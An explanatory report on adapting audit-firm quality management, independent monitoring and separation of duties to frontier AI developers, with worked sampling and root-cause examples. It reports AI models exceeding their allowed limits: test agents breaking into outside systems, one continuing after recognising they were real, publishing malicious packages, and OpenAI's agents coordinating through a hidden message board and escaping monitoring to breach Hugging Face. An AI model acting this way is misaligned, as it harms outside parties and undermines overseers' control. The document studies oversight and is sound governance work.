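# Independent monitoring and separation of duties in frontier AI developers' safety management

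## What are quality management, independent monitoring and separation of duties?

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. These companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks they test for, what safeguards they apply and who decides. For the most part, only the company itself checks whether it follows its framework. Outside specialists test particular models, and security auditors certify particular systems. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that these outside checks covered a company's governance, its organisational controls or its compliance with its own safety framework.

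Accounting firms, banks and government agencies long ago faced the problem of checking their own work. They have developed fairly standard ways of organising work so that mistakes are found, and most of the vocabulary for this comes from them.

### Safety work at a developer, step by step

The work begins with training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Some safety work can come earlier. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends keeping the burden of risk management small by doing it before the final training run.

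Then the company tests the model. Researchers usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some of these evaluations measure dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biology. Others look for misbehaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. A common hacking test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into another machine on a simulated network and retrieve secret information. Developers run many such tests with the usual safeguards off to learn what the underlying model can do. Anthropic gave this reason in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added that the practice is safe only if the test environment properly contains the model.

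The results guide the choice of safeguards. Engineers may train the model to refuse certain requests, or add classifiers, which are separate programs that block harmful requests and answers. Other safeguards limit who can use the model, log what it does, or protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the model. More tests follow. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before the developer decides about release.

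Meanwhile, the company's own staff use the model to write code, do research and manage computer infrastructure, and they can do so before the tests finish. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*).

Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, hold it back or release it with restrictions. A company may have a safety committee for this, or a formal gate that a model must pass, with rules on who can overrule whom. After release, staff watch for abuse and odd behaviour and respond to incidents.

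At each of these steps, someone does the work and someone should check it. Problems arise when the same person does both, or when the two people have the same boss and the same deadline.

### Why the doer should not be the checker

Suppose one employee in an office approves payments to suppliers and also reconciles the account each month, which means comparing the records with the bank statement. If the employee approves the same invoice twice by mistake, the only person who could notice is the one who already looked at it and thought it was fine. If the employee pays a made-up supplier, other people might never find out. For this reason, UCLA's *Segregation of Duties (Preventive & Detective)*, a page of everyday advice to university departments, includes the rule that whoever approves a purchase should not reconcile the monthly reports.

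The University of Florida's *Separation of Duties Overview* describes the rule as a way for a second person to discover errors, whether or not they were intentional. This reading is more useful than treating the rule as an accusation, as people tend to do. Honest errors are probably the more important case for AI safety, because a researcher who has spent months building a safeguard can be sincere and still be a poor judge of whether it works.

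Separation of duties, which American accountants often call "segregation" of duties, means dividing a task so that no person or team can both do something and approve or check it. Under the *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025), the rules that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets for federal agencies, different people should authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the assets involved.

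NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes two ways to enforce the principle, static and dynamic. A static rule names roles that the same user may never hold together, such as preparing paychecks and authorising them. A dynamic rule applies at the moment of access. Under the two-person rule, for instance, any authorised user can take the first step, but a different authorised user has to take the second. At a frontier developer, a static rule might bar the team that trains a model from signing off its safety tests, and a dynamic rule might require two people to copy the weights.

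Separation of duties can fail if two employees collude, and GAO accepts that it lowers the risk of managers overriding controls without removing it. A small team may also have too few people to split a task. In that case, GAO asks management to design an alternative control, and UCLA requires a detailed review by a supervisor. Having too few people could matter a good deal at AI companies because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, specialists who can review tests of a frontier model are scarce.

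### Quality management, monitoring and assurance

Separation of duties is a rule about who does what. An organisation also needs a broader system of quality management to check that the right tasks have been assigned.

A quality management system is the set of objectives, procedures, roles and checks an organisation uses to make its work reliably meet a standard. *What Is a Quality Management System (QMS)?*, from the American National Standards Institute, gives a similar definition based on processes, policies and responsibilities. "Quality" here means that the work comes out as the organisation intended every time, even in busy weeks, and has little to do with excellence. For example, one objective at a developer might be that no model goes into internal use before its hacking tests are complete. The system would then include the people who run those tests, the procedure that blocks early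 access, and a way to check whether the block works.

Audit firms already follow a quality management standard, the International Standard on Quality Management 1 (ISQM 1). The text published by the Australian standards board AUASB requires a firm to set quality objectives, identify and assess the risks to them, and design responses to those risks. Such a system is risk-based, meaning that the firm puts more effort where failure is most likely or would do the most harm.

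Monitoring means checking whether the system works as designed. ISQM 1 has required audit firms to do this since December 2022. *ISQM 1 monitoring and remediation* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), stresses that monitoring is continuous. A finding is anything monitoring turns up that may be wrong. If someone judges that a finding shows a flaw in the system, it becomes a deficiency, which the company must fix.

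All this does little good if the person monitoring has reasons to find nothing. Independence is freedom from interests, reporting lines and pressures that would bias a judgement. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) has a separate entry for objectivity, which is an unbiased attitude of mind. A fair-minded evaluator who reports to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date is objective but not independent. Separating duties doesn't by itself make the evaluator independent, because the person who does the work and the person who checks it may both report to that executive. ISQM 1, in the AUASB text, addresses part of the problem by requiring that whoever has operational responsibility for monitoring has a direct line of communication to whoever is ultimately accountable for the whole system.

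Assurance is an evidence-backed statement on whether controls are effective, made by someone not responsible for the work. It may be for the board, a regulator or the public. In listed companies and banks, it commonly comes from internal audit, which is part of the company but independent of management and reports to the board. Internal audit is the third line in the widely used "three lines model" of risk management. An outside firm can also provide assurance.

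### Two meanings of monitoring

At an AI company the word "monitoring" usually means something else. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks of many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agent monitoring is automated or human watching of what such agents do, often with a second AI model that reads the first one's actions or written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. When *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay of 2025, complained that companies were leaving internal AI use largely unmonitored, it was about agent monitoring. (Practice has changed since.)

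Agent monitoring is a safeguard, like a smoke detector. Monitoring in the management sense means checking the safeguards, as someone might check that a building's smoke detectors have batteries.

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered, by reviewing 141,006 test runs, that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during capture-the-flag tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they had it, and the earliest incident was in April. Anthropic concluded that watching the test logs in real time, which is a form of agent monitoring, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. It also concluded that somebody should have validated every internet path before the tests began. Someone monitoring the management system would have checked whether this validation step existed, who was responsible for it, and whether they had done it.

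An agent monitor and the organization around it can fail independently. Even a flawless monitor is no use if its alerts go to a team with no authority to stop a test. A monitor that misses most of what it should catch can appear to work for months unless somebody tests it.

### Why testing the models is not enough

Most outside checking of AI safety has so far consisted of testing models. Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce told NPR that these tests are among the industry's best evidence. But Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, finds it "very difficult" to draw many conclusions from the results beyond the test settings, and evaluators worry that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Even if tests measured a model's abilities exactly, a company could still do serious harm with it.

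Gomez and colleagues sort the risks by whether they arise in the model, in the technical and organisational systems around it, or in governance, meaning who decides and who can object or overrule. They argue that weak access controls, inadequate oversight and flawed safety processes make catastrophe more likely, and that tests of the model mostly do not cover these problems. They also expect results about models to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards, while a company's lines of authority rarely change. This ranking is their judgement rather than something they measured, but it seems reasonable.

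Internal use is the least intuitive of these risks, because in many industries an unreleased product can't hurt outsiders. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* gives the example of a car manufacturer, which can drive a prototype round its own campus without endangering pedestrians elsewhere. An AI model with internet access can harm outsiders even before release. In one of the incidents that Anthropic described, a model under test published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

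Access controls can fail whatever a model's properties, and tests of its capabilities don't show who can log in to it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic had restricted the model because it considered it powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. The group reportedly got in on the day the company announced a limited testing release, though it was apparently not using the model for hacking.

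Release decisions can also be rushed. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release, but got four and cut the scope of its assessment. A voluntary standard among evaluators puts the time often needed at 20 business days or more, NPR reported. A schedule that cuts testing short doesn't make a model dangerous, but it leaves whoever approves the release with less evidence.

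*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) borrows from other safety-critical industries the idea that hazards can arise from interactions between components even when none of them has failed. The Anthropic incidents come close to this. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner left the connection open, and the models looked for targets as the exercise required. However, the oldest of the three models also failed, because it carried on attacking after it had recognised that the systems were real. Tests can look for that kind of failing in a model, whereas the open connection resulted from a failing in the arrangements between two organisations.

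### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, these topics mostly concerned governance specialists. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event a "warning shot". Gioino reported that OpenAI's agent monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's three break-ins came to light in the same month. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access approaching an employee's. By mid-October six staff of the non-profit METR had desks at Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's Sam Altman had expressed interest in the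 same arrangement. But because the companies choose their own reviewers, experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* doubted how independent the reviews would be.

How would a risk-based quality management system work at a frontier developer? Which duties must the company assign to different people before anyone can trust its internal checks? If it has not separated those duties, can outsiders working in its offices make up for that?

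## How would a risk-based quality management system run at an AI developer?

An investor who reads a clean audit opinion can't tell whether the auditors worked carefully or skipped half the tests, and anyone who reads that an AI developer has tested its new model has much the same problem. Accounting regulators have responded with rules for how the whole audit firm manages its work, in addition to the rules for each audit. An AI developer could use these firm-wide rules as a starting point for its own quality management system.

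There are three main standards. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, IAASB (2020), issued the international one, ISQM 1. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued a similar standard, SQMS 1, which mainly covers audits of private companies. *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* covers audits of companies listed in the United States. It was issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress set up to oversee those audits.

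The American standards are recent. SQMS 1 took effect on 15 December 2025, the date given in the securities regulator's order approving QC 1000 (SEC, 2024). QC 1000 was due to take effect the same day, but the PCAOB postponed it to 15 December 2026. The PCAOB loosened several of the standard's provisions in September 2026 (PCAOB, 2026), and the SEC approved those changes on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026).

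All three standards follow roughly the same cycle. For example, an AI developer with a few thousand employees might want to test a model's safeguards before anyone inside the company uses that model with tools. The chief executive would answer for the quality management system, another executive would run it from day to day, and a head of monitoring would check whether it works. ISQM 1 has the same three roles.

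### Objectives and risks

A quality objective is an outcome the organisation wants to achieve. FRC's *International Standard on Quality Management (UK) 1* (2021), the British edition of ISQM 1, contains a long list of objectives that every firm must adopt, and each firm adds any others it needs. One objective, for example, is that a firm's financial priorities do not lead it to take on clients it should refuse. AI developers have no comparable list from a profession with settled standards, so a developer would have to write many of its own objectives. This weakens the analogy, because a company could run the whole cycle flawlessly with objectives that are very easy to meet.

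The invented company's objective is that nobody gives a model tools until the safety team has tested the safeguards around that exact version. The version matters because developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and a later checkpoint can behave differently from an earlier one. The company also needs to define what counts as passing the test. It might require that agent monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 misdeeds that testers have planted, and that an engineer tries to reach the internet from the model's environment and can't. If these details are vague, people will argue afterwards about whether anyone broke the rule.

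Next the company lists what could stop it from achieving the objective. Under ISQM 1 a firm looks for these quality risks largely in itself: its business model, its leaders' management style, its resources and its suppliers. The examples in the PCAOB standard include pressure to meet financial targets, highly concentrated authority and a shortage of skilled people, all of which are easy to imagine at an AI lab. The company's list might include these:

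- An engineer trains a tested model for two more days, then uses the new checkpoint as if it were the old one.
- A research team runs a model on a cluster of computers that the approval software doesn't cover.
- A manager facing a launch date grants an exception for the weekend, and nobody ends it.
- A contractor's test environment has internet access that everyone believes it lacks, as happened at Anthropic.

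The company should rate each risk before accounting for its safeguards. Otherwise a risk can look small only because of a control that nobody has checked. Rating risks this way is known as assessing inherent risk, and QC 1000 follows the same approach.

An AI developer would need to change one part of the auditors' definition of a quality risk. Under both ISQM 1 and QC 1000, something counts as a quality risk only if it has a "reasonable possibility" of occurring. That test suits auditing, where firms mostly worry about failures that are fairly common and moderately expensive, but it could lead an AI developer to exclude a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster. The developer should include an unlikely risk whenever the harm would be extreme. QC 1000 expressly includes deliberate deception by a firm's staff, and a developer would have to add deception by its models.

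The list also goes out of date. QC 1000 requires firms to reassess their risks every year and watch for changes in between. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would be released between yearly reviews. The company could instead review the list whenever it trains a more capable model or connects an existing one to a new tool.

### Responses

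A response is a policy or procedure that addresses a quality risk. In the standards, a policy states what people should do and a procedure is the action that carries it out. The response has to fit the reason for the risk. A reminder might be enough if engineers forget to request tests, but it will do little if they confuse checkpoints, because they think they are using a tested model.

In the example, the company's software computes a fingerprint for each tested checkpoint. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. When an employee tries to give a model tools, the software compares the model's fingerprint with the list of tested ones and blocks the request if it finds no match. An exception needs approval from two people on different teams and expires after 24 hours.

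A response can easily be mistaken for monitoring. FRC notes that a review of an audit in progress can look much like an inspection, and that its purpose decides which it is. At an AI developer, having a second engineer read the test report before a model gets its tools is a response, because it is part of the procedure for preventing failure. Monitoring would include a reviewer going back over last quarter's approvals to check whether second engineers actually read the reports.

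### Monitoring activities

Some monitoring is ongoing, built into daily work, and some happens at intervals. Under ISQM 1, a firm decides how much monitoring to do by considering why it rated each risk as it did, what has changed, and what earlier checks, complaints and outside inspections have revealed. Outside inspections can't replace the firm's own monitoring. QC 1000 similarly bars firms from relying solely on checks by others.

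Audit firms must also inspect at least one completed audit by each partner in every cycle. Under QC 1000, a firm whose cycle is longer than three years must show why that is adequate. Firms must also keep partners from being sure of at least one of three things: which audit the reviewers will pick, which parts of it they will look at, or when they will come.

At the hypothetical company, the heads of teams that run models with tools could have the role that partners have in an audit firm. Each year, reviewers would check some of every team's sessions without notice. The reviewers would have to come from outside the team and not have helped build the approval software, because ISQM 1 treats checking a control one helped design as a threat to objectivity.

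Reviewers who pick from the file of completed safety tests will learn whether those tests were any good, but they will never find a model that nobody tested, because it has no test record. To find one, they have to start from the computer logs, pick sessions in which a model had tools, and look for the safety test that should have come before each one. They should also try to load an untested checkpoint themselves to see whether the software stops them.

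ISQM 1 requires a firm to monitor its own monitoring process. If an outside inspector finds a flaw that the firm's reviewers missed, the firm has to consider whether its monitoring is also deficient.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose employees opened 200,000 sessions with tools last quarter. A reviewer picks 59 at random and finds that each was opened for a valid test. If 5% of all the sessions were invalid, the chance of picking 59 valid ones in a row would be about 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the sessions are invalid.

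This is a decent result for an hour or two of work, but 5% of 200,000 sessions is 10,000. To lower the bound, the reviewer needs many more clean records. The required number, *n*, is the smallest for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is no more than 0.05, where *p* is the highest faulty share the company will tolerate. For small *p*, this is about 3 divided by *p*. A bound of 1% requires 299 clean records, and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995, which still allows for almost 200 untested sessions a quarter. A bound of one in a million would require about three million clean records, which the company would take nearly four years to produce.

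The calculation also holds only if the reviewer picks records at random and recognises a faulty one on sight. The reviewer may well not recognise the fault if it is a weak test that everyone believes is good, and could then read all 200,000 records without finding anything wrong.

Anthropic's discovery of three break-ins among 141,006 test runs illustrates the problem. If each break-in was confined to a single run, a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. A sample of 59 would almost certainly have included none, and a reviewer could have correctly reported that fewer than 5% of runs involved a break-in.

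Sampling is a good way to learn whether people follow a procedure they carry out thousands of times, but it can't show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Where a computer can do the comparison, as with fingerprints, the company should check every record instead of a sample. It should also plant failures to test its safeguards against rare events, which might otherwise go untested for years.

Adding safeguards helps less when the same problem can cause several of them to fail. If two safeguards each fail less than 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail together less than 0.25% of the time. But in a company, the same deadline may lead a team to skip a test and a second engineer to skim the report, so the chance of both safeguards failing may be higher.

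### From findings to deficiencies

Suppose the reviewer's 59 sessions turn up two findings. In one session, the test record has no date, although the logs show that the test took place. In the other, the model's fingerprint doesn't match any tested checkpoint.

Not every finding is a deficiency. FRC lists factors to consider, including the number of exceptions relative to the sample size and the firm's expected deviation rate, whether similar findings form a trend, and whether another response covers the same risk. The missing date is a clerical slip that the company can correct. The mismatched fingerprint is more serious. One real exception among 59 records raises the upper bound on the faulty share from 5% to about 8%. To bring the bound back under 5%, the reviewer would need a sample of 93 records with only one exception.

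The team responsible might object that the session had no internet access and that agent monitoring was running throughout. One of the PCAOB's September amendments clarifies that firms can consider compensating responses like these when deciding whether a deficiency exists. The rule is reasonable because safeguards often overlap on purpose. But a company with many safeguards could use it to excuse almost any finding, so the reviewer should ask for evidence that the other safeguards worked in that session.

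The reviewer pulls 40 more of the same team's sessions and finds 11 mismatches. The software checks the fingerprint only when a model first arrives on a cluster, but this team keeps training its models afterwards. Under ISQM 1, a deficiency exists if the organisation has failed to set a necessary objective, has missed or misjudged a risk, or has a response that doesn't reduce the risk to an acceptably low level. Here the organisation had set the right objective and listed the risk, but its response had a design flaw.

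### Severity and pervasiveness

The company then has to evaluate the deficiency's severity, meaning how much harm it can do, and its pervasiveness, meaning how much of the system it affects. Under ISQM 1, a firm can consider how often the problem occurred, how large it was, how long it lasted and what else might have compensated for it.

A firm also investigates the root cause before rating a deficiency, because the cause can change the rating. If the 12 mismatches arose because the software's designers overlooked one team's unusual way of working, the deficiency may be severe without being pervasive. If they arose because a senior executive told teams to keep using updated checkpoints so that a launch would stay on schedule, the problem probably affects other safeguards too. In the 2024 text of QC 1000, an uncorrected flaw in leadership that affects the overall environment of the quality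 system counts as a major deficiency unless the firm can show otherwise.

The investigation can also change how the company views earlier findings. A reviewer who learns about the executive's instruction might reclassify three late test reports from the spring, which had seemed like ordinary slips, as part of the same deficiency.

An AI developer should probably put more weight than auditors do on what could have happened. If the 12 untested checkpoints did nothing harmful, the company may have been lucky. The same paperwork failure would be far more severe for a model that could copy itself to outside servers than for a weak one, even if both behaved perfectly.

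### Remediation

The company has to deal with the sessions themselves, by testing the checkpoints late and reading the logs to see what the models did, and it also has to find out what was wrong with its system. ISQM 1 similarly requires a firm to deal with any audit in which someone left out a required step, and a firm that carries out the missing step still has to ask what was wrong with its system.

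As the second repair, the company changes the system's software to compare fingerprints at the start of every session. Until the new version is ready, the head of the team must confirm each checkpoint by hand, which is slow and unreliable but better than nothing. ISQM 1 allows such interim measures.

Then the head of monitoring checks whether the repair was well designed, whether engineers installed it everywhere, and whether it works. In the example, reviewers wait for a few weeks of new sessions, draw another sample from the same team, and try to load an altered checkpoint. If the software loads it, the company has to attempt another repair. Under QC 1000, a deficiency stays open until the firm has fully carried out the remedy, tested it, and found it effective. This rule would be valuable at an AI company, where it must be tempting to close a ticket as soon as someone has merged the code.

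The head of monitoring reports the deficiency and the repair to the chief executive and to the executive who runs the system. Teams that use models with tools also need to know, because they may have the same problem.

### The yearly evaluation

At least once a year, whoever is ultimately responsible for the system has to reach a conclusion about it. Under ISQM 1 this is normally the chief executive or managing partner. There are three possible conclusions:

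- The system gives reasonable assurance that the firm is achieving its objectives.
- It does so except for deficiencies that are severe but not pervasive.
- It doesn't.

Guidance from the FRC adds that the result should feed into the appraisals of the people responsible for the system.

QC 1000 goes further by requiring both the chief executive and the person with day-to-day responsibility to certify a yearly report to the regulator, which the firm files on a form that PCAOB keeps non-public. A developer that copied the idea would have to decide who receives the report. Its board is the obvious candidate, and it should ask why if the report never contains an unfavourable conclusion.

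If the invented company installs the new software in late November and hasn't retested it by its evaluation date of 31 December, the chief executive can't treat the deficiency as closed. The second conclusion fits if the deficiency was severe but confined to one team, and the third fits if the pressure came from the company's leadership and weakened several safeguards.

Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of assurance. The conclusion also concerns the company's own objectives, and meeting an objective to test safeguards doesn't guarantee that they will hold. A chief executive could therefore truthfully sign the most favourable conclusion while the company was running a small risk of catastrophe.

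Another weakness is that the chief executive grades a system that he or she is responsible for. As adopted in 2024, QC 1000 would have required firms that audit more than 100 listed companies to appoint at least one person with no ties to the firm to evaluate the main judgements behind the yearly conclusion. The PCAOB removed this requirement in September 2026, before it took effect, as part of a package that it said would reduce costs without compromising investor protection. The PCAOB still inspects audit firms. If an AI developer adopted the cycle without a comparable inspector, its self-assessment would lack a good part of what makes an audit firm's credible.

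### What to monitor

The example covers one control, but a developer would have hundreds, spread across the three layers that Gomez and colleagues distinguish: the model, the systems around it, and governance.

Checks on the model address the source of danger most directly. They can show whether a test of hacking ability reflects what the model can do, or whether a classifier still blocks harmful answers when someone tries hard to bypass it. They are expensive and can delay a release. Many developers already have outsiders test their models, so some of the necessary arrangements exist. But these checks don't protect against theft of the weights, and they may be impractical for models that change every few days before release.

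Checks on the surrounding systems cover access controls, logs, agent monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors already know how to do much of this work, which makes it cheaper. These checks can show whether an alert reaches someone who can act on it, but not how dangerous the model is or how often attackers get past its refusals.

Governance checks are the cheapest, because they consist mostly of interviews and reading documents. They can also be the most misleading, because a reviewer who reads only the policies might be impressed by a company whose security is poor in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident policies in 2017 but failed to patch known vulnerabilities that attackers then used to get in.

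The invented company's objective depends on all three, so reviewers would need to know whether the safeguard tests can detect a dangerous model, whether the fingerprint software works, and who can grant exceptions. If resources are short, the surrounding systems seem the best place to start, since ordinary auditors can review them and the tests of models already get most of the attention.

The reviewers' conclusions also depend on the evidence they can see. An organisation chart shows who should approve an exception, and a written procedure shows how the software ought to behave. Reviewers need interviews, incident records and logs to learn what people really do. Gomez and colleagues argue that an auditor who can't get the necessary technical evidence should offer only limited assurance and explain what was missing.

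### How often to monitor

Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, moderate risks every 12 to 24 months and low risks every two or three years. People can plan for a yearly audit and still get their other work done. At an AI developer, however, the findings may be out of date well before the next audit. Gomez and colleagues describe how Anthropic reported in August 2025 that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model, then in November disclosed a campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work. A company that had planned its audits in the summer would have been relying on outdated information by the autumn.

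Quarterly audits would give more current findings, but they are rare even in dangerous industries. A formal audit can take several weeks, and the people who must give interviews and find documents are often the ones who run the safety tests. Gomez and colleagues would therefore reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident, when repeated checks can show whether a fix has lasted.

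An event can also trigger a review. Established methods for rapid reviews take six to eight weeks and give limited assurance. That is fast for an audit, but a review that begins on launch day will end about halfway through the usual interval between major model releases, when the next model is well into development.

In continuous auditing, software constantly collects evidence and tests controls. This catches problems early and spares staff repeated requests for documents. However, the software is expensive to build and gathers a lot of sensitive data in one place. Someone also has to check the software, then check that check, and so on, in principle without end. Gomez and colleagues consider continuous auditing the least mature option, but well suited to logs and access controls.

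These options work best in combination. The invented company could have software compare every session with the list of tested checkpoints, and have people examine a sample each quarter until they have found no problems for a year. It could review the rules on exceptions annually. A security incident, a new kind of tool or a large reorganisation would trigger an extra review. Reorganisations are easy to forget, but rapid growth can leave procedures assigned to teams that no longer exist. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025.

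The company would also have to update the audit plan itself, in addition to setting how often it audits each area. Professional standards for internal auditors call for a new risk assessment at least yearly, and the accompanying guidance suggests reviewing it every quarter. Without such updates, a company could complete every audit on time but spend most of its effort on the previous year's concerns.

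### Other designs

A developer could start from ISO/IEC 42001 instead of from accounting. This is a general standard for managing AI, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. Any organisation that makes or uses AI can adopt it and seek a certificate from an outside auditor. It contains most of the cycle, including risk assessment, internal audits, a review by management and correction of failures. The organisation chooses its own objectives and decides which activities the system covers, so outsiders can learn little from a certificate about how much risk it accepts.

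Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires a quality management system only from providers of high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in hiring or medical devices. It doesn't apply to a frontier developer merely because the company trains a powerful general-purpose model, which other articles cover.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from the non-profit SaferAI, is specifically for frontier developers. A company first states how much risk it will tolerate. It then chooses indicators of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and pairs them with indicators of how well its safeguards work. Once the danger reaches a given level, the safeguards must meet a required level of performance. The framework provides a method for setting a tolerable level of catastrophic risk, which the auditors' standards lack.

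| Design | Whom it binds | Main strength | What a frontier developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISQM 1 | Audit firms, where national regulators adopt it | A full cycle that ends in a yearly conclusion by a named leader | Safety objectives, and a way to handle rare but extreme risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a contract or law calls for it | Outside certification and regular internal audits | Limits on dangerous capabilities |
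| Article 17 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Legal force, with duties on testing, records and incident reports | Coverage of general-purpose models, and independent internal monitoring |
| SaferAI's framework | Nobody | Explicit risk tolerance that determines the safeguards | Detailed rules for grading deficiencies and retesting repairs |

A developer could reasonably use SaferAI's method to decide how safe is safe enough, and the auditors' method to check whether the company is doing what it decided.

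### What existing safety frameworks already contain

Developers' published safety frameworks cover the early part of the cycle fairly well. They list the dangers the company tests for, usually including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously in harmful ways. They also set capability thresholds and tie stronger safeguards to them. Gomez and colleagues note that recent models crossed thresholds for weapons-related abilities, which triggered stricter protections.

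But the risks in these documents are mostly risks from the model, whereas a quality risk is a way the company might fail to do what it promised. A framework might require strong access controls for a model with a certain hacking ability. It is much less likely to cover the risk that staff might test the wrong checkpoint, or that a manager might waive the controls before a launch.

Frameworks cover the later steps in even less detail. Some provide for a compliance review. In its 2024 policy, for instance, Anthropic promised an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. But frameworks rarely explain how the company would choose what to inspect, when a finding becomes a deficiency, how to rate a deficiency, or who has to confirm that a repair worked. They also don't usually require the chief executive to conclude each year, using one of a few prescribed wordings, whether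 the whole system is working.

A company may do some of this privately, and outsiders could not easily tell. Most of the missing steps don't require a scientific breakthrough. The company in the example could write its rules for findings and repairs in a few weeks, using the auditors' standards as a template. Finding reviewers who understand the tests and had no part in designing them would take longer.

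## How are safety failures traced to root causes and corrected?

On 5 July 2026, security staff at OpenAI discovered that AI agents under test had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. The staff shut down the server, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had found a new way onto the internet, and within a week they had broken into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

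The staff had corrected a failure without removing its cause. A correction deals with what has already gone wrong, but the same kind of failure can happen again if its root cause, the underlying condition that allowed it, remains. It is easy to mistake a correction for a solution because the alarm stops and everyone has other work to do. In this case, many agents still had tasks they couldn't solve and plenty of time to keep trying. They could also still find ways to cooperate, and the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know that the agents had been cooperating.

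### The steps of a root-cause analysis

*QM standards*, a Journal of Accountancy article on the American standard SQMS 1, includes an example of root-cause analysis from Joe Lynch of the consultancy Johnson Global Accountancy. Inspectors find that an audit team did too little to check what a client's fixed assets were worth. The senior manager had never audited such assets. The partner had experience with them but didn't supervise the manager, possibly because the partner had too many clients. The firm may have taken on those clients because it was under financial pressure. Training the manager would help with the next audit of fixed assets, but an overloaded partner would go on missing other mistakes.

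An investigator at an AI company could work in much the same way, starting with a timeline built from logs, messages and interviews. The timeline should record what happened and what each person knew at the time, because an alert that looks damning in hindsight may have been one of hundreds that week.

The investigator then looks for causal factors, which are events or conditions without which the failure wouldn't have happened or would have done less harm. They also need to explain separately why each safeguard that could have prevented, detected or stopped the failure didn't do so. Perhaps nobody had built it, somebody had switched it off, or it worked as designed but the design was wrong. If the design was wrong, retraining staff won't prevent the same failure from happening again.

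Comparing the failure with earlier findings also helps. Lynch advises firms to look for shared causes even among findings too minor to count as deficiencies, because several together may amount to a deficiency. SQMS 1 also encourages firms to investigate why something went well.

Finally, the company chooses its repairs and decides in advance how it will know whether they worked. Deliberately trying to cause the failure again gives an answer much sooner than waiting to see whether it recurs. If a failure happens at random about once every two months, the chance of a month without one is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, even if the repair did nothing. The chance of no failures falls to 5% only after about six months, three times the average gap.

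Choosing who should investigate is harder. SQMS 1 assigns this to people with operational responsibility for the quality system, who know it well and can change it. But they may have to conclude that their own decisions caused the failure. Lynch notes that some firms have someone from another department or from outside the firm conduct the interviews.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

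The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. Its report contains enough dates to reconstruct what the company knew:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using a shared server as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
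- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **4–5 July:** The agents' heavy activity made the server unavailable, and responders found that agents had taken control of it.
- **7 July:** Hacking tests resumed.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
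- **16–17 July:** Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **19–20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, and then to realise that its own agents were responsible.

Different people at OpenAI had noticed the message board in May and June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it or how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

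Hugging Face handled its own warnings better than OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses a language model to sort security signals, and the correlation between signals exposed the attack. OpenAI had signals in May, June and July, but apparently nobody connected them.

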